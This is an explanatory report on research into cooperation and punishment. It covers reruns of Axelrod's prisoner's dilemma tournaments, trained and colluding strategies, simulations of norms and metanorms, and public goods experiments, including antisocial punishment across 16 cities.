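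Most entries finished close to their original rank. The main exception was Danny Champion's, which had come within a point of tit for tat in 1980 and now fell from second place to 12th. It cooperates for ten rounds, plays tit for tat for fifteen, and then retaliates only against players who have cooperated in less than 60% of the rounds so far, and even then not every time. The program calculates that percentage from a count of the other player's cooperative moves, but it never resets the count between matches, so a match can begin with moves left over from the previous opponent. With 100 left over, for example, it would keep cooperating with a constant defector from round 26 until about round 167.

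Knight and his colleagues fixed this error, so the program that finished 12th was the corrected one. It is unclear whether the error affected the 1980 result, though it would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match separately. A new version they wrote from Axelrod's published description also finished well below second place, so Axelrod may have used a version of the program that no longer exists.

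In the rerun, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. This field suited tit for tat because, after its first win, many entrants wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it.

### Adding newcomers and noise

Knight and his colleagues then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 newer strategies from the library and worked out the result of adding every possible group of one to four, almost 79 million tournaments in all.

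| Newcomers added | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's entry wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

These are percentages of different fields rather than of repeated runs, so the 85% is not directly comparable with the earlier 63%. The last column is the most surprising because none of the newcomers won when added alone, even though they included the strongest strategies in the library.

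The preprint describes this as evidence of tit for tat's robustness. But in his own post introducing *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight argues nearly the opposite, that the field was unusually well suited to tit for tat and that generalising from it is a mistake. The second reading is more convincing, because these tournaments added only four programs to the original 63, so they mainly show that tit for tat is hard to beat in Axelrod's field.

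Noise changed the result much more. When each move in the original field had a 1% chance of going wrong, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit for tat no longer won. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, and tit for tat 70%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of tit for tat, probably because it can escape alternating defections. The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, who would have written different programs if Axelrod had warned them about errors.

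### Training a strategy on its opponents

The study's largest tournament combined all 272 strategies, 63 from 1980 and 209 newer ones. Borufsen's program did best of the 1980 strategies, finishing 16th with 2.735 points a round, while the winner scored 2.802. Computer training had produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it. One of the other four, Omega tit for tat, came third. Wolfgang Slany and Wolfgang Kienreich described this variant, designed to break out of alternating defections, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

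The old programs did better in the large field when there were errors. The best of them came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Apparently, some of the 1980 programs were too elaborate for the cooperative field they met, but their extra rules helped in a harder one.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how they trained such strategies. The winner of the 272-strategy tournament is a lookup table. It considers six moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Each can be a cooperation or a defection, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible situations, and the table lists a move for each. That allows 2⁶⁴ different tables, far too many to try one by one, so the researchers searched by simulated evolution:

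1. Start with 40 tables.
2. Play each table many times against a large collection of opponents and record its average score.
3. Keep the ten best, and fill the other places by combining and randomly altering tables.
4. Repeat for 500 generations.

The researchers also trained other kinds of strategy, including small neural networks. They ran their own tournament 50,000 times, with 176 strategies playing 200-round games. The eleven strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained, and tit for tat never came first.

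The best trained strategies never defected first, and they cooperated fully with other strong strategies. They were much harsher toward weak opponents that started defecting. The simplest of them remembers only the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 52% of the time after being exploited, 12% of the time after mutual defection, and never after exploiting its opponent.

Suppose the trained strategy's opponent defects once and then cooperates whatever happens. Tit for tat would retaliate once and go back to cooperating. The trained strategy overlooks the defection 52% of the time. Otherwise, it retaliates by defecting for the rest of the match, earning 5 points a round. Its expected score after the opponent's defection is therefore almost 4 points a round. Yet it always cooperates with an opponent that never defects, though that opponent would be just as easy to exploit.

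Like tit for tat, the trained strategies did well without winning many individual matches. The best lookup table outscored its opponent in about 48 of its 175 matches. A strategy that always defected outscored its opponent in about 162, but ranked far from the top on points.

The trained strategies had an advantage, though, because they had practised against many of the opponents they later met. The same applies to the 272-strategy tournament, where most of the field came from the same library. Training against those opponents may also explain why none of the trained strategies won when added alone to Axelrod's field. Harper and his co-authors acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. A strategy that people had designed to distinguish accidents from deliberate defections won their tournament with 5% noise, followed by two that had trained with noise, but it did not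 win with 1% noise.

### Two other contests

In 2012, the year before their work on generosity in evolving populations, Stewart and Plotkin ran a small tournament that included zero-determinant strategies, the kind that force a fixed relation between two players' scores. Harper and colleagues list one of the generous ones, ZD-GTFT-2, as a past tournament winner. It accepts a shortfall below 3 points a round that is twice as large as its opponent's. When Knight and his colleagues added the 2012 field to Axelrod's second tournament, it came first again:

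| Rank | Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZD-GTFT-2 | 2.834 |
| 2 | Borufsen's entry | 2.825 |
| 3 | Generous tit for tat | 2.819 |
| 4 | Tit for tat | 2.812 |

The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. Extortionate ones do badly in tournaments because they try to exploit every opponent, including those that would otherwise cooperate.

A team won an earlier contest by having its programs work together. To mark twenty years since Axelrod's book, researchers recreated his tournaments in July 2004 and April 2005, as the organisers recount in *The iterated prisoners' dilemma*. They added noise and allowed people to enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs in 2004 and took the top three places, according to Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*.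 Those programs made up about a quarter of the field, which Glynatsi and Knight put at 233 and Harper and colleagues at 223.

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe the method, which they had used as the Southampton team, in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Every program starts with a prearranged sequence of moves that identifies it to the others. Ordinary members cooperate with one another and defect against outsiders. When they meet the team's chosen leader, they keep cooperating while the leader defects.

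If the opening code takes 8 moves of a 200-round game, the leader can earn 5 points in each of the other 192 rounds. That totals 960 points, compared with 600 for steady mutual cooperation over the whole game. The ordinary member earns nothing in those rounds. It also defects against the leader's rivals, which lowers their scores.

Noise could garble the opening code, so the team borrowed error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable lines, so that members could still recognise each other if a move went wrong. A longer code is more reliable but uses up more of the match. Once two members had recognised each other, accidents did little damage, because neither would retaliate.

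When the University of Southampton (2004) announced the victory, a team member said that its solution beat tit for tat. That was true of the leading program, but the ordinary programs in the group had given up their own chance of winning. The method works because a tournament rewards the single highest scorer, and it would be much less attractive to players who depended on their own points. However, the team's paper reports that the method remained effective under noise in other formats, including simulated generations like Axelrod's.

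In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament along with newer data and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the definition of success and the payoffs.

### Which of Axelrod's lessons survive

To find lessons that depend less on any one field, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments. They drew a random selection from 195 strategies each time and had it play four versions of the game, with and without noise and with fixed or random endings. No strategy did well in all four. Their advice differs from Axelrod's on several points:

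| | Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Niceness | Never defect first | Be nice if there is no noise or games are long |
| Reciprocity | Return both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short games, and be generous when there is noise |
| Envy | Don't try to outscore the other player | Be a little envious |
| Cleverness | Keep the strategy simple and clear | Complicated strategies can do well |
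| The field | – | Cooperate about as often as the average player |

Niceness is the trait that holds up best against other fields of opponents. In games of fixed length without noise, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.21 with noise, and these strategies had no advantage when games had both noise and random endings.

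Reciprocity also remains effective, but the right amount of forgiveness varies. Other things being equal, a strategy that always cooperated after being exploited ranked about 30% further down the field than one that never did. With random endings the difference was 41%, and with noise it was only 6%. Forgiveness therefore does the least harm where mistakes are common, which agrees with the earlier work on noise. The paper also claims that generosity helps even without noise, but its evidence is mixed. Many winners forgave about half of all defections, and another group hardly forgave any.

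The disagreement about envy is partly a matter of definition. Axelrod warned against comparing scores, whereas Glynatsi and colleagues measured how closely a strategy's behaviour resembled extortion. A player can exploit a weak opponent to earn more points without caring who is ahead. The trained strategies fit that description, since their training rewarded only their own average score. Axelrod's warning against trying to outscore an opponent still holds, but his advice not to exploit weak opponents does not.

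Axelrod's advice against being too clever has held up worst. Complicated programs need not discourage other players from cooperating, because they can cooperate fully with anyone who cooperates with them. They do need either a good idea of which opponents they will meet or a lot of practice against them, so simple rules remain useful to someone who has neither.

The new advice to match the field's average rate of cooperation may explain much of tit for tat's early success. Most winners cooperated about as often as the average player, and tit for tat gets close to that rate automatically by copying each opponent. Matching it deliberately is harder because a player seldom knows the average in advance. Very different strategies can also produce the same rate. In a field that cooperates half the time, a player who tosses a coin matches the average but cannot reward cooperation or punish defection.

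## Punishment in groups and the problem of who pays for it

Members of a group can punish a free rider without hurting everyone else if they keep contributing and fine the free rider separately. In the earlier public goods game, three contributors had 24 tokens each and the free rider had 44. If one contributor, Ann, pays 5 tokens to fine the free rider 15, the free rider drops to 29, less than the 32 they would have had by contributing, and the other two contributors lose nothing.

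But Ann is now down to 19 while the other two still have 24. If the free rider contributes in the next round because of the fine, all three contributors go from 24 to 32. Ann gains 8 tokens for the 5 she spent, and the others gain 8 without spending anything. Each contributor would rather leave the punishing to someone else, and if the group never meets again, Ann has lost 5 tokens. Henrich and Boyd (2001) therefore call punishment a public good, which second-order free riders exploit by cooperating but never punishing.

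### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod simulated a group of 20 players to see whether punishment of this kind could keep a norm alive. Each player has two inherited traits. Boldness is the willingness to defect when others might notice, and vengefulness is the probability of punishing a defection the player has seen. Each trait has one of eight values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, set at random at the start. The program works like this:

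1. Give each player one chance to defect per round. Each time, draw a visibility between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given other player will notice.
2. The player defects if their boldness is higher than the visibility. A defection earns 3 points and costs each of the other 19 players 1 point.
3. Anyone who notices the defection punishes it with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. Each punishment costs the defector 9 points and the punisher 2.
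4. After four rounds, players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring. Those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Bring the population back to 20, and occasionally mutate a trait.
5. Reset the scores and repeat. Axelrod ran 100 generations, five times over.

Very little vengefulness is needed to make defection a losing move. If the visibility is 0.5 and the others' average vengefulness is V, a defector can expect 19 × 0.5 × V punishments, which cost 85.5V points. This is more than the 3 points gained once V exceeds about 0.035. Five players with the lowest vengefulness above zero are enough, even if the other fourteen never punish. (Offspring depend on relative scores, and a defection also costs every rival a point, so defectors lose their advantage only when V reaches about 0.047.)

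Even so, vengefulness tends to die out. Players in this model don't change their behaviour after being punished, so punishment works only by leaving bold players with fewer offspring. That helps everyone else equally, but only the punisher gives up points to bring it about. If everyone's boldness is 4/7, each player notices about three defections a round and loses about 25 points a generation by punishing them all. Each punishment takes 9 points from one rival, which lowers the average score of the punisher's 19 rivals by less than half a point, while the punisher loses 2.

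As vengefulness falls, boldness becomes profitable again and spreads. Once everyone always defects and nobody punishes, each player gains 3 points a round and loses 19 to the others' defections, a net loss of 16. If nobody defected, each would score zero.

Axelrod's five runs produced three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm should usually collapse in the long run. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reprogrammed the game and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed.

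### Punishing people who don't punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm. If a player notices a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the 18 players other than the defector has the same chance of noticing this as of noticing the original defection. Anyone who notices punishes the lenient player with a probability equal to their own vengefulness. As before, the punished player loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

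With a visibility of 0.5, a player who lets a defection pass loses 18 × 0.5 × 9 × V, or 81V, points on average. A player who punishes the defector loses 2, so vengeful players now lose less when V exceeds 2/81, or about 2.5%. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs.

In Axelrod's model, the same trait controls both kinds of punishment, so a player who punishes defectors also punishes those who let defectors go unpunished. The model therefore doesn't need a further norm for punishing players who ignore the metanorm. Galán and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link, because players who followed the norm but left its enforcement to others would do better.

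### The metanorm over a longer run

Even with the link, the norm was less secure than Axelrod's five runs suggested. Galán and Izquierdo repeated the metanorms game 1,000 times and then changed one setting at a time:

| Version of the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, after 100 generations | Norm almost always established |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Norm usually collapsed |
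| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Norm collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Penalty for leniency, and its cost to the punisher, cut to a tenth | Norm collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Norm established in almost all runs |
| Each parent chosen as the higher scorer of a random pair | Norm collapsed quickly, and almost always in the long run |

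The norm fails partly because it keeps boldness so low. The few remaining defections are ones that hardly anyone is likely to notice, so hardly anyone notices when a witness ignores them. Even if everyone else is fully vengeful, a witness loses more by ignoring a defection than by punishing it only if the visibility is above 1/81, or about 1.2%. Below that, lenient players do better. As they spread, leniency becomes even safer, and boldness eventually returns.

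If defections stop, vengefulness no longer affects anyone's score and can drift to a low level, much as always-cooperators can drift into a population playing tit for tat. A lower mutation rate leaves more time for this drift because new defectors appear less often.

This also explains the odd result that a larger temptation to defect protects the norm. When everyone is fully vengeful, raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 increases the boldness that selection favours from about 2.4% to 6.5%. The extra defections are easier to notice, so ignoring them remains risky.

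Galán and Izquierdo defend simulating a million generations, which may seem irrelevant to any real society, on the grounds that nothing in the model fixes how long a generation lasts and that the question was whether metanorms can prevent a collapse or only delay it. The result for smaller penalties is more damaging because that collapse came quickly. Under Axelrod's settings, a player can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could lose up to 3,078 for leniency. Yamagishi and Takahashi, quoted in the replication, write that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who failed to complain. At a visibility of 0.5, cutting the penalty for leniency to a tenth of its original size raises the vengefulness needed to make punishing worthwhile from about 2.5% to 25%.

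### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

The penalties in these games would enforce a useless rule just as well as a useful one. Suppose a group of 20 requires its members to wear a costume that costs each of them 5 points and benefits nobody. Everyone else fines a rule-breaker 1 point, and failing to do so also counts as breaking the rule. A member who alone refuses to wear the costume saves 5 points but loses 19 in fines, so members keep wearing it. The calculation would be the same if the rule required something useful, such as work on a flood wall.

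Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, that punishment can sustain a norm whether or not it benefits the group. As Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) summarise the result in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a small minority of dissidents cannot displace an established norm that includes a rule to punish deviants. A norm's persistence is therefore no evidence that it benefits the group.

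The argument assumes that most people already punish. In Axelrod's norms game, a player who sees and punishes every defection loses 38 points a round by doing so if the other 19 players all defect, but only 0.38 if each defects 1% of the time. Once a norm is established, punishers therefore do only slightly worse than second-order free riders, and a weak force favoring punishment can sustain it. In Henrich and Boyd's model, that force is conformism, a tendency to copy whatever is common. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) relies on selection between groups, since groups with more punishers can sustain more cooperation. Neither force much helps the first few punishers, who lose the most by punishing.

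### When people can stay out

Hauert and colleagues found that punishment can emerge if people are free to stay out of the game. Their model repeatedly draws five people from a population of 100. Those who stay out get a safe income of 1. Those who join can contribute 1 to a pot or defect by contributing nothing. The pot triples and is shared equally among the participants. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1. If all five join, each earns 2 when everyone contributes and nothing when nobody does.

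Each unit contributed returns 3 divided by the number of participants to the contributor, so contributing loses money in a group of five, where the return is 0.6, but makes money in a group of two, where it is 1.5. When defectors are common, people do better by staying out, so the groups that still form are small and contributors can spread. Groups then grow larger, which makes defecting tempting again.

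If the contributors are simple cooperators, defectors exploit them and the cycle starts again. Punishers are much harder to exploit. One defector among four punishers ends up with −1.6, while each punisher has 1.1.

The researchers calculated how often each type would make up nearly the whole population when mutations are rare:

| Rules | Punishers | Cooperators | Non-participants | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
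| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Optional, with fines for staying out | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% |

Fining people who stay out backfires because it makes it harder for punishers to become established. Punishing cooperators who don't punish makes little difference, unlike in Axelrod's metanorms game, because their failure to punish is visible only when a defector is present, and in this model punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom all present at once. For the same reason, cooperators can gradually spread among punishers without being noticed, which eventually allows defectors to return.

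The model applies only when people have a safe alternative that doesn't depend on what the participants do, such as gathering mushrooms instead of joining a hunt. It doesn't apply to the climate because, as Hauert and colleagues point out, nobody can opt out of it.

### Punishing together

In the models so far, punishers act alone and regardless of their chances of success. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that this is unrealistic. People in small societies gossip first, and usually punish only when most of the group considers punishment legitimate.

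Their model uses groups of 18, with a 0.96 probability of another round. Punishers begin by giving up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. If too few do, they defect and don't punish other defectors. Each punisher also loses less when more people punish together, because an outnumbered target is less likely to hurt anyone. If four people punish together, each loses a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a quarter as much.

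Requiring a minimum number of punishers reduces the temptation to leave punishment to others. Suppose each punisher acts only if at least three others will. In a group with exactly four punishers, cooperation ends if any one of them drops out. In a group with five or more, one could drop out and avoid the burden of punishing without ending cooperation, and in a group with three or fewer, their signals achieve nothing. These gains and losses balance at a stable mixture of punishers and others. People who cooperate under threat but never punish can replace the outright defectors in this mixture, but they don't drive out the punishers.

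Coordination alone does not get punishment started. If groups form at random, a rare punisher is usually the only one in the group, and loses by signalling without achieving anything. If members are slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07 (a rough estimate for human foraging groups), rare punishers can spread when each contribution gives the group four times what the contributor gives up and punishers need no more than three partners. They can't spread when the group gains only twice what the contributor gives up. Even with a minimum of four punishers in 18, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains possible with stricter requirements.

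The model depends on honest signals, so signalling has to cost enough to deter people who would call for punishment and then leave it to others. It also assumes that the total cost of punishment falls as more people join in. This seems reasonable for a physical confrontation, but less so if the main cost is time spent investigating. If the total cost stayed the same however many joined in, punishers would have to be much more common before they could persist.

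### Paying in advance

A group can also pay for punishment from a shared fund, as a county does when it hires a sheriff. In pooled punishment, players pay into the fund before the public goods game begins, without knowing who will free ride, and the money is used to fine those who do. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares pooled punishment with peer punishment, in which individuals impose the fines themselves.

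Peer punishment is more efficient because it costs nothing when everyone contributes. A county has to pay its sheriff even in a year without crime. In the optional game above, a full group of contributors would earn 2 each under peer punishment. A fee to fund punishment in advance, say 0.3 each, would reduce that to 1.7 in every round.

The fee also makes pooled punishment more stable because it exposes second-order free riders before anyone defects. Under peer punishment, people who are unwilling to punish can't be identified until a defection occurs. When players imitate successful strategies, pooled punishment prevails if the fund also fines those who don't pay the fee. If it fines only those who don't contribute to the public good, players can skip the fee without being fined, and peer punishment prevails.

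Sigmund stressed in a lecture that pooled punishment, too, emerges only if people can opt out of the game. Pooled punishment also needs an honest collector, since a sheriff could pocket the fees or fine the innocent.

### Refusing to help

People can punish others without making themselves worse off. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) links the public good to mutual aid. People who contribute are in good standing and receive help when they need it. Failing to contribute puts a person in bad standing, and others can then refuse to help them without losing their own good standing.

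Suppose each of the four players in the public goods game later needs help once, and each of the other three can give help worth 8 tokens at a cost of 2. A member in good standing receives 24 tokens of help and spends 6 helping the others. Free riding saves 12 tokens in the public goods game but forfeits the 24. A free rider who also stops helping saves another 6 but still ends up 6 tokens worse off than a contributor. Anyone who refuses to help the free rider saves 2 tokens, so punishing has no cost to pass on to others.

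The economic historian Avner Greif described a similar rule among eleventh-century Mediterranean traders. No member of their coalition would employ an agent who had cheated another member. If the cheat later traded on his own account, an agent who cheated him did not count as a cheat.

Refusing to help free riders works only if others know the reason for the refusal. If they see only the refusal, a member who turns away a free rider looks as selfish as one who turns away a contributor. Keeping track of everyone's standing also takes effort, and some members may leave that to others. Fowler (2005), in *Human cooperation*, questioned whether the model had solved the second-order problem, and Hauert and colleagues noted that it does not explain how such a norm could begin.

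*Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) models players who can help, refuse to help, or pay to punish. It covers every norm in which a person's new reputation depends on their action and the recipient's reputation, and it allows for mistakes in assigning reputations. Costly punishment usually lowered the population's average payoff, and in most cases people did better by refusing to help defectors. But people can refuse help only to someone who will need it from them, and the drivers queuing for petrol in 1979 had no future help to withhold from a queue-jumper.

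## What experiments with people show about punishment

A selfish person would not pay to punish a stranger they will not meet again, since any improvement in the stranger's behaviour benefits somebody else. Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students with the four-player public goods game described at the start of the report. In half of the rounds, after contributing, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could give them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token and later points cost more, so that all ten cost 30 tokens.

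At these prices, one contributor could make free riding unprofitable by spending 4 tokens on three punishment points. These would cut a lone free rider's income from 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than the free rider would have earned by contributing.

Some students stayed in the same group for ten rounds, and others joined a new random group in every round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between sessions. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

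| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

When punishment became possible halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had been punished. Many free riders evidently expected punishment. The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points the player received. In the fixed groups, 89% of players who were punished after keeping some tokens back gave more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

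Strangers still had a tiny chance of meeting again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no two people ever met twice. People punished much as before, even in the last round, so the hope of future gains cannot explain their behaviour. Fehr and Gächter suspect that people punish out of anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine running into someone who had given 2 tokens when the rest of the group had given about 16. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average reported anger was 5.7, compared with 3.8 when the rest had given only about 5. That fits their explanation, though people who imagine being angry may not behave like people who are losing money.

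### Whether punishment is worth the expense

Punishment can leave a group poorer even when it raises contributions, because the punisher and the target both lose tokens. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment by the fourth round, and strangers only by the ninth. In the last round, the gains were roughly 20% for fixed groups and 10% for strangers. Once everyone believes the threat of punishment, it costs almost no tokens to maintain, but people had to punish a good deal before the others believed it.

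In 2008 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported that the highest earners in their experiment rarely punished. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton replied the same year that punishment pays if the game is long enough. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites their work for the point that groups need many interactions to recover what they spend on punishment. Both findings can be true, because punishment may make a whole group richer over time while the members who leave punishing to others still earn the most.

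In a commons, punishment alone does even less for a group's earnings. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested communication alone, fines alone, and a single discussion followed by fines. Participants in these experiments divided their tokens between a shared resource, which yielded less when people overused it, and an alternative that paid a fixed 5 cents a token. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the results. These come from the version with the stronger temptation, in which each person had 25 tokens a round:

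| Rules | Share of the maximum return | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No communication, no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Fines only | 39% | the gain disappears |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

A person paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. People did this often, although standard theory predicts that nobody would. They did it more when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to the fee. Most fines went to people who had overused the resource. A few seem to have come from people who had been fined and were retaliating against the most restrained users, whom they suspected of fining them.

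People who talked face to face and agreed on how much to take kept to the agreement 87% of the time, even though they made their choices in private and afterwards learned only the group's total. The rate was 95% when each had only 10 tokens and cheating was less tempting. Standard theory predicts instead that talking makes no difference, because nobody can enforce a promise. If the total was too high, people could only complain, and one called the unknown culprit a "scumbucket". Ostrom reports that complaining often brought the culprit back into line.

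The table doesn't show exactly how much the fines added to the talking, because the groups without fines talked before every round, while those with fines talked only once. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, a later experiment with a shared resource, found that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not people could communicate. Communication was much more effective. A likely reason is that people sharing a commons have to agree on how much each may take before they can tell who is cheating, and fines don't help them agree.

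People may also use fines better when they have chosen them. Ostrom describes six groups, all with experience of the earlier games, who could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that agreed on a plan with fines earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The two that reached no such agreement earned 56% and had a defection rate of 42%. Six groups is a very small sample, and those that managed to agree may have been more cooperative to begin with. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach reported in 2006 that people who could choose between groups ended up moving to the one with sanctions.

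### Punishing people who cooperate

Nothing in these games prevents people from punishing those who contribute the most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this happens a great deal in some places. They had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the same four-player game in fixed groups, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. They adapted the design from *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002). Each token that a punisher spent took 3 from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them. The table gives average contributions in half of the cities:

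| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind had taken place in the United States and western Europe, where punishment had always raised contributions.

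Students in every city punished free riders about equally hard. The cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. People in Boston and Melbourne hardly did this, whereas people in some cities punished generous members as severely as free riders. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less people contributed (the rank correlation was −0.90) and the less low contributors raised their contributions after being punished. This makes sense, because raising your contribution is a poor way to avoid punishment if people also punish high contributors.

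Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players couldn't tell who had punished them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects. People who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, and this link was clear in seven cities and weaker or absent in the rest. When people do know who punished them, they can retaliate directly, which is known as counter-punishment. Nikos Nikiforakis reported in 2008 that this possibility makes cooperators less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation then breaks down. So punishing somebody can cost much more than the fee the experimenter charges.

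Herrmann and colleagues also compared their results with national surveys. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. They conclude that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and police. That is plausible, but the countries they compared differ in many other ways, and the participants were all students.

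It is also unclear whether antisocial punishment causes low cooperation or the other way round. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied how many people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was common, the reverse of the pattern across cities. The paper suggests that low cooperation in some cities may be a result of antisocial punishment rather than its cause. This doesn't fully fit the 16-city study, where people in the cities that went on to spend the most on antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been punished. They may have expected antisocial punishment, or they may have trusted one another less from the start.

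Some antisocial punishment may be impulsive. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, asked people to memorise numbers while they played a public goods game. People given longer numbers did more antisocial punishing but punished free riders just as much as others did.

### The same experiment in 360 versions

Most of these studies used one or two versions of the game, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the people or only because of the rules. In the 2025 preprint *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied fourteen features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for up to 30 rounds. In some versions people could chat, reward one another or see what the others earned. The researchers recruited 7,100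 people online and compared each game with punishment to an otherwise identical game without it. They ran 160 such pairs once each to look for patterns, then ran 20 new pairs eight to twelve times each to check those patterns.

To compare the versions, they put each group's earnings on a scale from 0, what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the second set of games, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82% of what people had, but lowered the earnings score from 0.72 to 0.68. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the drop in the first set, from 0.71 to 0.63, was clearly significant. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.81 in the version where punishment helped most, and fell from 0.72 to 0.40 in the version where it did the most harm.

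That range probably overstates the real differences, because the best and worst of twenty results are partly due to luck. The researchers estimate that only about a third of the variation reflects differences between the games. The average result also depends on how well people cooperate without punishment, because punishment can raise contributions much less when they are already high. In these games, people contributed about 74% without punishment, compared with 38% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups and 19% in their groups of strangers.

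Whether people could communicate mattered most. When the researchers scrambled this feature in their statistical model, its prediction errors grew by 60%, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only when people could chat. This counts slightly against the argument that punishment is beneficial in the long run, although Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, even without talking, were better off with punishment within ten rounds. The price and severity of punishment hardly improved the predictions, perhaps because the model had fitted chance patterns in the first set of games.

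The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second set. Both groups' average predictions were barely more accurate than guessing the same average figure every time, and none of the 553 people predicted the results better than the model. So even people who know the research well seem to be bad at judging whether punishment will help a particular group.

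Communication may help partly because it lets people agree on whom to punish. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment worked better the more people joined in. Players could message one another, and each group either left written advice for the next group or had some members stay on to join it. Over successive groups, players became better at punishing defectors together. This gives some support to the models of coordinated punishment, in which people punish only when enough others are willing to do so.

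### Punishment outside the laboratory

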